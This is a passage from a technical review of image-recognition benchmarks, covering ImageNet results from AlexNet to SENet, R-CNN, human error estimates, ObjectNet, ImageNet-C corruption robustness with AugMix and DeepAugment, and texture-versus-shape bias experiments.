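Krizhevsky and colleagues cut the top-5 error by 8.7 points, about a third of the Fisher-vector system's errors. All three systems learned from the same labelled photographs, so the gain in accuracy on ImageNet came from the change of model rather than from more or better labelled images. "Model" here includes the learned filters, the depth, the altered copies of the images and the days of GPU time. The table doesn't show that the network would also have been more accurate with far fewer images, and given its tendency to overfit, it might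 not have been. It also doesn't measure robustness, since the test photographs came from the same source as the training ones.

The paper's ablations, which changed one part at a time, give some idea of where the accuracy came from. Response normalisation, which damps a value when neighbouring feature maps are strongly active at the same position, lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points, and letting the pooling windows overlap lowered it by 0.3. The two-GPU network had an error 1.2 points below that of a one-GPU version with half as many filters in most convolutional layers, a difference due to size. Even if these gains added up, they would total 2.7 points, well short of the 8.7-point improvement. The colour changes lowered the top-1 error by more than a point, and removing any convolutional layer made the results worse. ReLU mattered mainly for speed. In a small four-layer network, it reached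 a given training error six times faster than the older tanh function.

Depth may explain part of the gap between convolutional networks and Fisher vectors. In 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman stacked Fisher vectors in several layers, which clearly improved on ordinary Fisher vectors and gave results competitive with convolutional networks. The ordinary Fisher vector in the 2010 table was therefore not the best that hand-designed features could do. But the stacked version used a central idea from convolutional networks, and few competitors took this approach.

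### Deeper networks, 2013 to 2017

The winning top-5 errors, for teams that used only the supplied training images, were:

| 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.4% | 11.7% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

The 2013 winner, the company Clarifai, averaged the predictions of several large networks. Much deeper networks took the first two places in 2014. Google's GoogLeNet applied filters of several sizes side by side and used extra layers to reduce the number of feature maps before the convolutions that required the most computation. Oxford's VGG, with an error of 7.3%, used up to 19 layers and mostly 3×3 filters. Two 3×3 layers in a row cover the same area as one 5×5 filter, but with 18 weights instead of 25 for each pair of input and output feature maps, and with an additional ReLU in between.

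Adding more layers soon stopped helping. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers and found top-1 errors of 27.9% and 28.5%. The deeper network was worse even on its training images, so overfitting was not the cause. A 34-layer network could in principle copy the 18-layer one and have the additional layers pass their input on unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

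Their remedy, the residual network or ResNet, makes it easy to find. A shortcut adds a block's input x to its output, so the block computes

y = F(x) + x

and its layers have to learn only the difference F(x). To pass the input on unchanged, they need only push their weights towards zero. With shortcuts that added no parameters, the error of the 34-layer network fell from 28.5% to 25.0%. He and colleagues went on to 152 layers, which still needed fewer multiplications than VGG's 19, and won in 2015 with a combination of networks. They did without dropout.

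The organisers' slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* by Park, Liu and colleagues, show how little extra training data helped by the end. One team had an error of 2.74% with only the supplied images and 2.71% when it added outside data. The overall winner, SENet, had an error of 2.25% without outside data. It added small branches that strengthen or weaken whole feature maps depending on the image. Between 2012 and 2017, the winning error fell by a factor of seven with the same supplied training set. This extends the lesson of the 2010 table, although faster computers also helped, and years of tuning on the same validation images may have too.

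### Detection with R-CNN

At the 2012 competition workshop, researchers argued over whether AlexNet's success would carry over to detection on PASCAL VOC. Girshick and colleagues answered with R-CNN ("regions with CNN features"). A separate program first proposes about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to 227×227 pixels, runs it through a copy of AlexNet to get 4,096 features, and scores these with one linear SVM per class. Where regions overlap heavily, it keeps the one with the highest score.

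PASCAL VOC has too few labelled objects to train a large network from scratch, so the group first pretrained the network on ImageNet classification. Further training on regions from PASCAL added 8 points of mean average precision. On the 2010 test set, R-CNN reached 53.7%, against 33.4% for deformable part models. The gain varied widely by class, with average precision rising from 17.8% to 70.0% on dogs but only from 35.5% to 35.9% on bottles.

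A rival system used the same region proposals with SIFT and visual words and scored 35.1%, so better proposals do not explain R-CNN's lead. ImageNet pretraining might explain some of it, since R-CNN learned from over a million photographs that the part models never used. The PASCAL result shows that learned features transfer well to a harder task, but unlike the ILSVRC-2010 table, it doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data.

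ILSVRC's detection contest moved in the same direction. The winning precision rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014, and to 73% by 2017. The training set grew in 2014, but *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that the Amsterdam team's 2013 system gained only 3.7 points when retrained on the larger set. Most of that year's rise must have come from something other than the extra data.

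### The human estimate and the "nearly solved" reading

The same paper is the source of the 5.1% human error rate that people still quote for ImageNet. The organisers built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 classes, each with 13 example photographs, and asked an annotator to choose five classes. Andrej Karpathy, a member of the Stanford laboratory that ran the competition, practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, at roughly a minute each. His error rate was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12.0%. Karpathy also wrote about the exercise in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014).

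The figure is one annotator's score after some practice. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* still treats it as the best available measure of fairly high human performance. It is based on 1,500 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 6%. More practice or a second opinion would probably have lowered the error rate. At least one annotator was right on 97.6% of the 204 images that both had labelled.

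Karpathy and GoogLeNet also failed on different pictures. More than a third of Karpathy's errors came from fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, and about a quarter from not realising the correct class was on the list. GoogLeNet was good at breeds but often missed small or thin objects. Photographs with colour or contrast filters accounted for 13% of its errors, and paintings, sketches, toys and other depictions for about 6%. None of Karpathy's errors came from a small object or an abstract depiction. He made only one error on a filtered photograph, and the organisers didn't attribute it to the filter.

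In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by the group that later built ResNet, reported a top-5 error of 4.94% and included "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in its title. Microsoft announced that its system had, for the first time, classified the ImageNet classes better than people. A Google group reached 4.8% at about the same time. (*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits the achievement to ResNet, which came ten months later.) The improvement over the estimated human error of 5.1% was much smaller than the uncertainty in that estimate, but this mattered less once ResNet reached 3.57%. Many people concluded that object recognition was nearly solved, and the organisers retired the classification contest after 2017.

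This reading relied heavily on the top-5 score. ResNet's 34-layer version still got its first guess wrong on a quarter of the validation images. The organisers had described the dataset as "far from saturated" in 2014. Even when they took the best entry for each class from three years of competition, accuracy ranged from 100% on 121 classes down to 59% on the hardest, which included hooks, water bottles and velvet. Detection precision was 62% in 2015. ILSVRC also drew its training and test photographs from the same kind of source, so a system could win without taking the test that Torralba and Efros had set in 2011, which was to recognise objects in a different collection.

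## ObjectNet: familiar objects in unusual positions and places

In 2019 Barbu and colleagues at MIT and IBM gave ImageNet-trained networks a demanding version of that test. For ObjectNet, they paid people to photograph household objects instead of collecting pictures from the web, and told them where to put each object, which way to turn it and where to hold the camera.

### Taking the photographs

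Mechanical Turk workers took the photographs in their own homes, using a phone app. The app described an object in a few words but showed no picture of it, to avoid steering workers towards one type of chair or kettle. It then randomly chose a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of 50 rotations, and a viewpoint (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees). An animation showed a labelled box turning from the object's usual position to the required one. The box stayed on the camera screen as a guide, and workers matched its orientation to within about 20 degrees.

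The group started with 420 kinds of object and dropped those that workers could not easily move, safely handle or find at home, such as beds, fire alarms and golf clubs. This left 313 classes. Almost 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the group kept 50,000, as many as in ImageNet's validation set. Some workers who lacked an object photographed a picture of it on a screen. Reviewers rejected an image only if it clearly broke the instructions, because stricter sorting would have favoured objects that people find easy to recognise.

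ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and only the 18,574 images in those classes can be used to test an ImageNet network without modifying it. ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids adjusting a model's parameters on the images. Each image has a red border one pixel wide so that researchers can spot ObjectNet images that have slipped into a training set. Testers must remove this border. Such overlap is a known problem, since ImageNet was found to overlap with a popular collection of bird photographs.

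### Why random assignment matters

Suppose that 80% of web photographs of plates show a kitchen and 20% a bathroom, and that the proportions are reversed for hair dryers. A network that used only the room could tell plates from hair dryers 80% of the time. As in the sea lion example, testing it on photographs from the same source would not reveal that it ignored the objects. If the room for each photograph were chosen at random, the same network would be right only half the time.

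Rotation and viewpoint are less often clues to an object's class, but a network that has seen an object only in its usual position may not recognise it in another. *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) reports tests in which a person slowly rotated objects in front of the iCub robot's camera. Mugs and soap dispensers in ImageNet mostly stand on tables, and the ImageNet-trained network failed at regular intervals, whenever the object turned away from the vertical.

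Some patterns remain despite random assignment. Workers held some objects in their hands more than others, some classes tend to have particular colours, and some objects are hard to balance in odd positions. ObjectNet contains only things that people can move around indoors, so it excludes ImageNet classes such as geysers and sea lions.

### A loss of 40 to 45 points

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks, from AlexNet to PNASNet-5L, a 2018 design. On the shared classes, accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, whether they counted top-1 or top-5. (The paper writes "40-45%", but MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models* makes clear that these are percentage points, and gives a fall from a high of 97% to between 50% and 55%.)

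The paper plots most of the scores on a graph and states only one in the text, a top-1 accuracy of 29% for ResNet-152. *ImageNet-Hard* later printed top-1 scores for several well-known networks:

| Network | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 14.2% | 41.9 |
| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 28.3% | 43.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 27.6% | 41.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 36.2% | 39.6 |

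The ImageNet scores here cover all 1,000 classes, so the losses are approximate. Small differences between papers also mean little. For example, ResNet-50 did better here than the deeper ResNet-152 did in the original test, probably because the two groups prepared or scored the images differently.

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, accuracy rose by about 20 points on ImageNet and 22 on ObjectNet, so the gap between the two hardly changed. People do much better. Seven annotators in a small pilot scored about 95%, although their task, saying which objects were in the scene, differed slightly from the networks' task.

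### Background, rotation and viewpoint

Barbu and colleagues broke down ResNet-152's accuracy by background (the room), rotation and viewpoint. For each object class, they ranked the settings of each factor from best to worst, then averaged the accuracy at each rank across classes. The gap between the best and worst settings was about 15 percentage points for background and viewpoint, and 20 for rotation. When they kept only the better settings, accuracy returned most of the way to its ImageNet level.

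These figures probably overstate the effects. Even if the room made no difference, one room would have the highest accuracy in each class by luck, and the ranking would average these lucky results. A typical class has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room, so chance could separate the best of four rooms from the worst by 10 points or more. Keeping only the better settings has the same problem. The breakdown is consistent with all three factors causing errors, but it is weak evidence for how much each one matters.

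The group also made a single exception to its own rule and trained on ObjectNet. It retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the images from the shared classes and tested it on others:

| Training images per class | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 8 | 39% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 64 | 50% |

On 11 other datasets, eight images per class had typically added about 37 points, compared with 10 on ObjectNet. Barbu and colleagues concluded that the varied positions and settings made the objects hard to recognize, not some quirk of the photographs that a network could quickly learn. The comparison is a little unfair because ResNet-152 had already been trained on these classes in ImageNet, whereas the other datasets mostly required it to learn new ones. Retraining the last layer also only reweights features from the earlier layers, so it could not help much if those layers respond poorly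 to an upturned chair. Although MIT News reported that the networks "improved only slightly", the 21-point gain is about half of the original loss.

### Borji's crops

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the test did not separate recognising an object from finding it. Unlike most ImageNet photographs, a picture of a chair in a living room may also contain a table, a lamp and a rug, with nothing to indicate which one the network should name. Barbu and colleagues had described their objects as centred and rarely hidden, often against fairly plain backgrounds, but *ImageNet-Hard*, like Borji, describes ObjectNet as having more distracting objects than ImageNet.

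Borji drew a box around the target in all 18,574 images and ran six networks on the boxed regions. Their accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole images. For bananas, it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. The gain was only 10 to 15 points over the scores that Barbu and colleagues had published, because Borji's networks had done worse than theirs on the whole images. The original code was not available, and Borji suspected that Barbu's group had improved its scores by combining predictions from several altered copies of each image. The larger figure is the better measure of the effect of cropping, since nothing else changed.

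Even with 30 points added, the best published results on ObjectNet would be at least 15 points below those on ImageNet. Borji therefore accepted the main finding, that networks do far worse on ObjectNet, but disputed the size of the drop.

Cropping removes neighbouring objects and much of the background and enlarges the target, but it does not change the object's pose, so an upside-down chair stays upside down. The 20 to 30 points that Borji recovered by cropping therefore reflect clutter, background and size, and the rest of the drop must come from pose, viewpoint, unusual examples of a class or poor photographs. Borji noticed some wrong labels, objects half hidden by hands, and pictures that people could barely make out, but did not count them.

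Clutter can hurt even a network that has trained on cluttered scenes. In an extended version of *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) trained copies of a small ResNet on everyday scenes from the COCO collection. Accuracy was 66.9% for the copy trained and tested on whole images and 78% for the copy that used only the boxes around objects. D'Amario, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect with dog breeds in *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions*. Networks needed fewer examples to learn the breeds when the researchers cropped out the background, which is unlikely to reveal the breed.

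*ImageNet-Hard* took cropping further by trying 324 framings of every image and counting a network as correct if it got any of them right. Even with this very lenient scoring, ResNet-50 reached only 76.8% on ObjectNet, whereas 324 random guesses among 113 classes would include the right answer about 94% of the time. Detection models, which learn from scenes with many objects, had trouble too. In *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, Borji (2022) reports that one such model's average precision fell from 51.2% on COCO to 23.9% on ObjectNet. Borji marked only one object per photograph, though, so the model may have lost precision by correctly detecting unmarked objects, such as a second chair.

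### Pose on its own

A cleaner way to measure the effect of pose is to turn an object and change nothing else. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, did this with computer models of 17 objects, including a fire engine, a park bench and a shopping cart. They placed each object on three fixed backgrounds and compared upright views with rotated ones. All 38 networks they tested were less accurate on the rotated views, by 14.5 to 45.5 points (29.5 on average). Accuracy was lowest when the object had turned by about 90 degrees.

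This is good evidence that pose alone, without clutter, can cause large losses. It doesn't show how much of ObjectNet's loss is due to pose, because there were few objects and Abbas and Deny had chosen ones that a ResNet-50 recognised easily when upright. The effect was also much smaller in real videos that people had made by walking around objects, which show the back and sides of a bench, for example, but seldom its underside. Accuracy on frames from those videos was only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same classes.

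### How long people need to look

ObjectNet's images might be harder for people as well as models. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* by measuring how long people needed to see an image to recognize the object in it. They chose 50 classes that ObjectNet and ImageNet share, took 2,500 images from each dataset, and cropped each image to the target object. Viewers saw each image for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed immediately by a scrambled pattern to interrupt further processing. They then chose one of the 50 classes. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest time at which most viewers got it right.

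After more than 200,000 answers, the two datasets looked about equally hard for people, and most images in both were easy. ResNet-50 did worse on ObjectNet at every level of difficulty:

| Minimum viewing time | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 94.4% | 80.3% | 14.1 |
| 50 ms | 95.5% | 79.7% | 15.8 |
| 100 ms | 85.2% | 62.9% | 22.3 |
| 150 ms | 84.7% | 53.3% | 31.4 |
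| 250 ms | 79.6% | 44.8% | 34.8 |
| 10 s | 64.7% | 27.0% | 37.7 |

This comparison is fairer than Borji's because it crops the images in both datasets. A substantial gap remains that neither clutter nor difficulty for people can explain, and it widens on the images that people need longest to recognise. However, Mayo and colleagues picked ObjectNet images in which the cropped object was centred and clear, but took all of ImageNet's validation images for the 50 classes. This may have made ObjectNet look easier for people than it is.

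Other evidence suggests that unusual poses do slow people down. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people shown objects for 40 milliseconds recognised 90.2% of the upright ones but only 69.8% of those in unusual poses. With unlimited time, they recognised 98.9% of the objects in unusual poses. People therefore seem to need extra processing to recognise an object in an unusual pose, though a second or two is nearly always enough.

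### Better designs or more data

Barbu and colleagues expected diminishing returns from more data. Boris Katz, one of the group, told MIT News, "You can't view an object from every angle and in every context." The group thought larger changes to network design, aimed directly at rotation, viewpoint and background, might bring the next big improvement.

Abbas and Deny, by contrast, found that convolutional networks and newer designs had similar trouble with rotated objects, while networks trained on very large datasets generally lost less accuracy. The best of these was trained on 300 million images. The amount of data was not the only factor. A smaller network trained by the same method on the same images did no better than many trained on far fewer, and the method included training on rotated copies of images. Later models trained on web images and their text also recovered much of the loss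 on ObjectNet itself. *ImageNet-Hard* reports that one version of OpenAI's CLIP scored 66.3% on ObjectNet and 75.0% on ImageNet.

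## ImageNet-C: recognition under noise, blur and weather

ObjectNet's photographs differ from ImageNet's in several ways at once, whereas ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's own validation photographs, degraded by computer. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to measure how well networks cope with poor images.

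### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

The 15 corruptions fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the particle nature of light; and impulse noise, which scatters stray coloured pixels.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

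Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered copies of the 50,000-image validation set. Where possible, the program adds random variation, so that the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know how networks handle corruptions they were not trained on. They therefore specify that researchers should not train networks on any of the 15 test corruptions, and that anyone who does should say so. Training on other distortions is allowed. They also supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur.

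### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet's average error is 92.3% under impulse noise but only 56.5% under changes in brightness. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error by AlexNet's:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ Eᴬ(s,c)

Here E(s,c) is the network's top-1 error on corruption c at severity s, and Eᴬ(s,c) is AlexNet's. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

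The relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it compares how much accuracy the two networks lose:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [Eᴬ(s,c) − Eᴬ(clean)]

Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% on clean images to an average of 88.6% across the five severities, and ResNet-50's rises from 23.9% to about 70.9%. ResNet-50's corruption error is therefore 70.9/88.6, or 80%, and its relative corruption error is (70.9 − 23.9)/(88.6 − 43.5) = 47.0/45.1, or 104%. ResNet-50 makes a fifth fewer mistakes than AlexNet on the noisy images, but the noise raises its error by about 1.9 percentage points more.

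### From AlexNet to ResNet

The same pattern holds across the 15 corruptions:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |

These figures imply an average error on corrupted images of about 79% for AlexNet and 61% for ResNet-50, which makes ResNet-50 clearly the better choice for classifying poor photographs. The corruptions lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both networks, about 35 percentage points for AlexNet and 37 for ResNet-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better architectures had made networks more accurate in general, but that robustness itself had barely changed.

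That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. AlexNet gets so little right under heavy noise that its accuracy can't fall much further, so subtraction makes it look more robust. As a proportion, AlexNet kept about 37% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 kept about 51%. The average also hides large differences between corruptions. ResNet-50's relative score was 62 for brightness and 79 for fog, but 132 for JPEG compression and 146 for elastic stretching.

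Some other designs improved on both measures. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet with parallel branches in each block, had a clean error of 22.9%, only a point below ResNet-50's, but an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6. The larger ResNeXt-101 scored 62.2 and 80.1. DenseNet-121, which passes features directly between many layers, was less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but had a lower mCE, at 73.4. That 3.3-point gap may not be due to the design, because retraining the same network can shift its mCE by as much. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) trained their own ResNet-50, which had the same clean error as the original but an mCE of 80.6 instead of 76.7. ResNeXt-101's lead of 14.5 points over the original ResNet-50 is much too large to explain this way.

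Researchers have since applied the formula to models that answer questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses 49 types of corruption and finds that models still rank differently under mCE than under a relative measure.

### People and networks on distorted images

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared networks with people instead of with AlexNet. People and networks sorted images, distorted in twelve ways, into 16 broad categories, such as dog, chair and truck. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing. Three to six people took part in each experiment, giving 82,880 answers in all.

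People and three ImageNet networks (VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152) did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were more accurate on every other distortion, by a small margin at low contrast and a larger one under noise, blur and rotation. The networks also made different mistakes from people. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle, whereas people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the categories.

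Geirhos and colleagues then trained copies of a ResNet-50, each on a single kind of distortion. Every copy beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. A network of this design can therefore learn to recognize objects under heavy noise, but the skill didn't transfer. A copy trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to the 6.25% expected from guessing when tested on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel. Training on uniform noise and testing on salt-and-pepper noise also failed, although the two look much alike to people.

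Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Two further networks were each trained on eight kinds of image, with one of the two noises left out. They reached high accuracy on everything they had trained on, but only 11% to 14% on the missing noise, where a network specialized for that noise scored above 70%. Both were trained on only about a fifth of ImageNet's images, and more might have helped somewhat. Even so, the results show why ImageNet-C prohibits training on its test corruptions, since a network trained on them could score very well and still fail on a new kind of noise.

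### AugMix and DeepAugment

Augmentation means training on altered copies of images, as AlexNet's makers did with crops and mirror images. AugMix tries to make the copies so varied that a network cannot simply memorise a particular distortion. It applies three random chains of operations to an image x, each chain consisting of one to three steps such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colour levels. It then blends the three results, A₁(x), A₂(x) and A₃(x), with each other and with the original:

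x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·[w₁A₁(x) + w₂A₂(x) + w₃A₃(x)]

The weights w add up to 1, and AugMix draws them and m at random for each copy. Training also includes a penalty when the network's predicted probabilities for the original (p) and two altered copies (p₁ and p₂) disagree:

loss = L(p, y) + λ·JS(p, p₁, p₂)

L is the usual classification loss for the correct label y. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the three predictions are from their average and is zero when they are identical. To follow ImageNet-C's rule, Hendrycks and colleagues took an existing set of operations, removed its contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness adjustments, and used no noise or blur. Some of the remaining operations, such as reducing the number of colour levels, still alter colours. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%.

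Tests on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes, suggest which parts matter. Random chains alone cut the average error on corrupted images from 26.9% to 17.0%. Blending them reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty for disagreement reduced it to 11.2%.

DeepAugment, from Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, produces stranger copies. It passes each training image through a network built to compress or enlarge pictures, and randomly damages that network along the way, for example by zeroing some of its weights or reversing their sign. The output still shows the object, but with odd colours and textures. The classifier trains on these copies and the clean images together:

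| Network and training | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 |
| ResNet-50, both | 24.2% | 53.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 20.7% | 66.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram pretraining | 17.8% | 51.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, both augmentations | 20.1% | 44.5 |

With both methods, ResNet-50's mCE fell by 23 points while its clean error hardly changed, so the model became more robust to these corruptions but not more accurate in general. The last three rows compare augmentation with more data. Pretraining on about a billion Instagram photographs, labelled only by their hashtags, reduced ResNeXt-101's mCE by 15 points. The two augmentations reduced it by 22 points without any new photographs, though the extra data improved accuracy on clean images more.

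### Gains on a known list

A lower mCE could mean that a network copes better with poor images in general, or only that its training images happened to resemble the 15 corruptions. Speckle noise is a simple case. It is not among the 15, and training on it lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 68.3. Nearly three quarters of that fall came from the three noise corruptions, while the scores for zoom blur and fog did not move. (The noises here did transfer to one another, unlike those of Geirhos and colleagues, so failure on a new noise is not inevitable.)

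The resemblance between training augmentations and test corruptions can be less obvious. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained some networks on overlaid copies of images with geometric changes, such as small shifts, and others on overlaid copies with colour changes. No training image contained motion blur, but the networks trained with geometric changes did much better on it, while those trained with colour changes did not. Several shifted copies laid on top of one another look very much like a blurred photograph. Excluding the test corruptions from training by name, as AugMix does, therefore doesn't guarantee that they are new to the network.

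Mintun and colleagues measured how closely training alterations resembled test corruptions by recording how each changed the features in a network's last hidden layer, averaged over many images. For each corruption, they took the distance to the closest of 100,000 sampled training alterations. Across 512 augmentation schemes on CIFAR-10, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

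They also built a second list for ImageNet. From 30 new corruptions they picked the ten least like ImageNet-C's, including checkerboards and sparkles, and set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 found both lists about equally hard. The table gives average errors, without dividing by AlexNet's:

| Training | ImageNet-C | New list | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
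| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 points | 6.7 points |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, looks as good as AugMix on ImageNet-C but loses almost all of its advantage on the new list of corruptions. AugMix and DeepAugment keep somewhat more than half of theirs, so ImageNet-C overstates their gains too. The gains also varied by corruption, with the combination of AugMix and DeepAugment cutting the error by 31 points on one kind of striped noise but by about 2 on dark sparkles.

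The Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt-101 had nearly the same error on both lists of corruptions, 38.1% and 39.2%. This suggests that whatever it gained from the additional photographs was less specific to ImageNet-C, although Mintun and colleagues did not test the same network without the pretraining. On 1,000 real blurry photographs from Flickr, AugMix and DeepAugment together reduced ResNet-50's error by 7 points, compared with about 20 on ImageNet-C's artificial blurs. Researchers disagree about whether robustness to corruptions carries over to natural shifts in general.

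### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Large pretrained models have since overtaken the scores above, which date from 2021 or earlier. In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues tested 58 models on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes and found that scores had levelled off, though they suspect that web training images already contain such corruptions. Humans no longer had an advantage either, as the best models matched or beat the best human observers on newly invented distortions. DINOv3 was the most robust of the models compared on ImageNet-C in its own paper, *DINOv3* (2025). It learns its features from unlabelled images and needs labels only for a final linear classifier.

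Not every web-trained model does well on ImageNet-C. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that a mid-sized version of CLIP, with no training on ImageNet's labels, scored 66.7% on clean ImageNet images and 25.5% on ImageNet-C. They also tried more than 20 methods that adjust the model or its predictions during testing, and the best raised the ImageNet-C score to 30.9%. Such studies usually use only the highest severity, so these figures should not be compared with ResNet-50's average of about 39% over all five. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a similar average for CLIP, 25.7%, with scores ranging from 13.0% under Gaussian noise to 55.0% under changes in brightness. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined six large models from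 OpenAI and Meta and found that even mild, everyday edits such as JPEG compression and contrast adjustment changed the models' features enough to reduce classification accuracy.

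## The texture experiments and the dispute over what they show

Noise and blur spoil an object's surface detail more than its outline, and they impaired recognition more in the ImageNet networks of the 2010s than in people. This difference would make sense if networks recognised an elephant mainly by its wrinkled skin and people mainly by its shape. In 2018 a group in Tübingen tested this idea and reported that networks trained on ImageNet have a strong "texture bias". Many researchers adopted the term, but others have since disputed both the test and the name.

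### Images with conflicting cues

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested networks on silhouettes and edge drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. This was weak evidence about texture, because a network trained on photographs might fail on any drawing. They therefore made images that kept the surface detail of photographs but combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

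The technique, called style transfer, adjusts the pixels of a new image until its features in a trained network meet two conditions. At each position, they should resemble the features of the cat photograph, which keeps the cat's contours in place. Over the whole image, pairs of features should occur together as often as they do in the picture of elephant skin. The program measures this with

G(i,j) = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) × Fⱼ(p)

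where Fᵢ(p) is the value of feature map i at position p. Like a bag of visual words, G records which features occur but not where, so matching it copies the wrinkles without the elephant's outline.

The group combined 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 textures, both spread evenly over 16 classes such as bear, bottle and truck. Many manufactured objects have no typical surface, so the group used pictures of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles, as their textures. This produced 1,280 images, 80 of which paired a class with itself and so had no conflict between shape and texture. All four networks in the experiment had classified every source image correctly.

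Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. For the networks, the group mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes onto the same 16. The score is

shape bias = N(shape) / [N(shape) + N(texture)]

where N(shape) counts the answers that match the image's shape and N(texture) those that match its texture. All other answers drop out. When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the test, their ResNet-50 gave the shape class for 11.7% of images, the texture class for 48.4% and another class for the remaining 39.9%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7/60.1, or 19.5%.

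In the original experiment, shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A network trained on Open Images, another large photograph collection, had a similar bias to one trained on ImageNet. People still leaned towards shape when they were told to go by texture. In a further control, the group filled a silhouette with texture and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias was weaker.

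### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

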